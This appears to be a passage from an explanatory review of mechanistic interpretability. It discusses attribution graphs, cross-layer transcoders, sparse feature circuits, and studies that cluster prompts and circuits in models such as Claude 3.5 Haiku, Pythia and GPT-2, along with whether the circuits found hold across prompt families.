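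Agreement between models doesn't prove that a group is real either, because models trained on the same data can learn the same errors from it. If one hospital's blood pressure monitors read too high, every accurate model may treat that hospital's patients as a separate group, even if they are as healthy as patients elsewhere. New patients from the same hospital would seem to confirm the group, so a researcher would need to check the monitors or use data from other hospitals.

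## Single prompts, families of prompts and whole language models

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An attribution can show which words in the prompt mattered to the output. Many researchers also want to explain how the model computes the output from the prompt, so they look for a circuit, a small set of internal components that together produce a behaviour. A circuit may be intended to explain the output on one prompt, on a family of prompts such as two-digit additions, or on any text at all.

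In each layer of the model, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information at each position. All these components read from and add to the same running list of numbers, the residual stream. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as many internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each internal feature stands for a single idea, such as "the word digital". These features are different from input features like x1.

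### One prompt at a time

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to explain Anthropic's models one prompt at a time.

1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks from internal features. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the model on the prompt and freeze the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head copies from. Add an error term wherever the transcoder is off, so that the output matches the model's exactly.
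3. Draw an edge from each active feature to the later features it affects. The edge's weight is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Group similar features by hand, suppress one group in the real model, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

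For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

The team estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Frozen attention is one reason for the failures. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that were active just after the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct, because the model did that through attention. If a language model used attention to choose between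 the switching model's two formulas, the graph for an input with negative x6 would connect x1 and x2 to the output and leave out x6. Shapley values also leave out x6 for such an input when the background contains only inputs with negative x6.

Freezing attention also ties the graph to its prompt, since another prompt can produce different attention patterns and activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a function around one point, which works nearby but can fail further away. The graph omits inactive features that would matter on other prompts. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show what would happen with an invented name.

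It can even be hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Larger transcoders tended to have more specialised features.

### Reading the weights

The strength of a direct connection between two internal features does not depend on the prompt. For a feature s and a later feature t, it is

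V = (sum of the vectors that s adds to the residual stream before t reads it) · (the vector that t uses to read it).

A table of these values for all pairs would be a global explanation, but it would omit connections that pass through attention. The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so even two features that are never active on the same text can have a large V. For example, many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature had no clear relation to games.

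Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying V by

E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ],

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features and E is the average over a large sample of text. If the features are never active together, the result is 0, however large V is. More of the top connections then made sense, but the result now depends on the texts in the sample. It also misses inhibition. If s always prevents t from becoming active, the two are never active together, so a connection that matters gets a score of 0. The team concludes that global connections remain mostly hard to understand.

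They had their clearest success when they restricted the prompts. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of these prompts. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into features for sums ending in 5. The weights apply to every prompt, but the researchers needed a family of prompts to decide which weights to read, so this is closer to a group explanation than a global one.

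The small domain also helped the team find mistakes in their labels, because they could plot exactly which additions activated a feature. They had mislabelled some features when they had only seen examples from ordinary text. For example, they had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

### Families chosen by the researcher

Most circuit research starts with a family of prompts that the researcher wrote. A standard task is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The researcher generates many sentences from templates, averages each component's effect over them, and keeps the components with large effects.

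Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They measure a circuit's faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average score on the family, M is the full model, C is the model with every component outside the circuit held at its average value, and ∅ is the model with all components held there. A faithfulness of 0.8 could mean that the circuit keeps 80% of the performance on every prompt, or that it keeps all of it on four prompts in five and none on the fifth. This is the aggregation bias of a global average on a smaller scale.

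Keeping a circuit small can also make it less faithful to the model. Marks and colleagues limited one circuit to 86 nodes to keep the annotation manageable. It covered sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete", and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

### Early attempts to find the families

Two early studies tried to discover families of prompts by clustering, much as SpRAy did for images. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's abilities consist of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. To find these skills, they represented each prediction by its gradient, which lists how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the error on that prediction. If two predictions use the same part of the model, their gradients should point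 in similar directions. The similarity of two gradients is

1 − arccos(c)/π,

where c is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, ½ for perpendicular gradients and 0 for opposite ones.

They took 10,000 tokens of ordinary text to which the smallest Pythia model had given a probability above about 90%, and sorted them into 400 clusters. Many but not all of the clusters showed a coherent behaviour. In most, the model predicted the same token each time, but one consisted of number sequences that continued with different numbers.

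Michaud and colleagues call their method "neither very principled nor scalable" and say that the right number of clusters is unclear. Clustering also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which they consider unrealistic. The method misjudged the sizes of the groups even when they tested it on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. The frequencies of the subtasks fell with rank as a power law with exponent 1.4, so the tenth most common subtask was about 4% as frequent as the most common. The sizes of the clusters implied an exponent of about 1.1, which would make the tenth about 8% as frequent.

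A year later, Marks and colleagues clustered predictions by Pythia-70M and computed a circuit for each cluster, which gave them thousands of circuits. They tried several representations:

- For 8,192 predictions, they used the model's activations or the estimated effect of each component on the correct answer. They chose the number of clusters that gave the most clusters with more than one member. This rule favours small clusters, since its maximum would be 4,096 pairs.
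- For 100,000 predictions, they used gradients compressed to 30,000 numbers each, and clustered them with k-means.

Two clusters that seemed to represent single mechanisms turned out to combine several. In the first, the model predicted the word "to". One mechanism handled phrases like "They were excited to" and another handled phrases like "They asked us to", so splitting the cluster might have separated them. The second cluster contained number sequences. Some features increased any number by one, while others recognised a repeated pattern around a particular number, such as 3. The two kinds of feature work together, so regrouping the prompts probably wouldn't separate them.

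Marks and colleagues describe evaluating such clusters as an open problem. Evaluation in both studies consisted mostly of reading the clusters, and both used a model that is tiny by current standards.

### Clustering whole circuits

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt and compares the circuits. Its method, ACC++, finds the earlier components that made each attention head attend where it did, a step that attribution graphs leave out. However, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the feed-forward blocks' outputs.

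The prompts were indirect object sentences with two orders of names and 15 wordings. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. For example, two circuits that have 100 connections each and share 80 overlap by 80/120, or 67%. The researchers then grouped the circuits using average linkage.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of names. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that matched the wording of the prompts. The clustering didn't use labels for name order or wording, so the match is good evidence that the groups are real. The two results also show that the same prompts can form different families in different models, which nobody could tell from the prompts alone.

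In GPT-2, the same attention head copies the name to the output in both clusters, but it receives different signals in each. In the prompt "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier components mark Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them only suggestive.

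They also tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by the order of names and then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with the languages' syntactic distance (0.83) and with their distance in the family tree (0.88), but these correlations are based on only six pairs, all drawn from the same four languages.

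Other recent methods group a model's internal features rather than prompts. *ADAG* (2026) divides the features from a set of questions about capital cities into 64 groups, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also groups features automatically. Grouping features makes graphs easier to read, but it doesn't show which prompts share a mechanism.

### Does a circuit hold for other prompts?

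*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines circuit stability as how consistent a model's circuit is across subtasks. Evidence on circuit stability is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found that different templates trigger different circuits, and that these circuits fall into two clearly separate groups. If so, changing the circuit found on one template may not control the model's behaviour on another.

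*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports the opposite for agreement. Interventions on one circuit scored 83% for control of the verb on the original template and 81% to 88% on most altered versions, though adding an adverb before the verb was an exception. Activations from other templates also worked in the simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work in the others.

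Both results could be right, because a model may have two routes to the correct verb, either of which works on both templates. A search on one template might find the first route, and a search on the other might find the second. The two circuits would then overlap little, even though each transfers to the other template.

Overlap between circuits also has to be compared with a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade text. In one case, rewording the instruction gave a circuit that overlapped with the original by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, and random ones by less than 5%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample would. Also renaming the prompt's field labels had a larger effect, with an overlap of 38.8% to 55.7% in one comparison, depending on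 how many connections the researchers kept.

Circuits can also differ in detail but share a core. Marks and colleagues found that their circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of their features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models represent concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. The resulting graphs varied, but the most predictive features appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A random feature is an easy baseline to beat, since most features are inactive on any given prompt.

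A circuit may work on more prompts than its explanation covers. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested a published circuit for indirect objects on two kinds of prompt that, according to its explanation, it should have failed on. The circuit succeeded on both and did much better than the full model. The explanation was therefore incomplete, and the circuit was not faithful to the model on those prompts.

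Most of these tests use short sentences from templates and one narrow task at a time, and several use very small models. None groups ordinary text by attribution graphs and then checks on new prompts whether each group's shared graph predicts the effect of suppressing a feature. Anyone who tried this would first have to decide which features count as the same, because prompts with the same answer can activate different features, as the twelve "during" prompts did. Ameisen and colleagues grouped such features by hand, and no automatic method they tried could replace this step.
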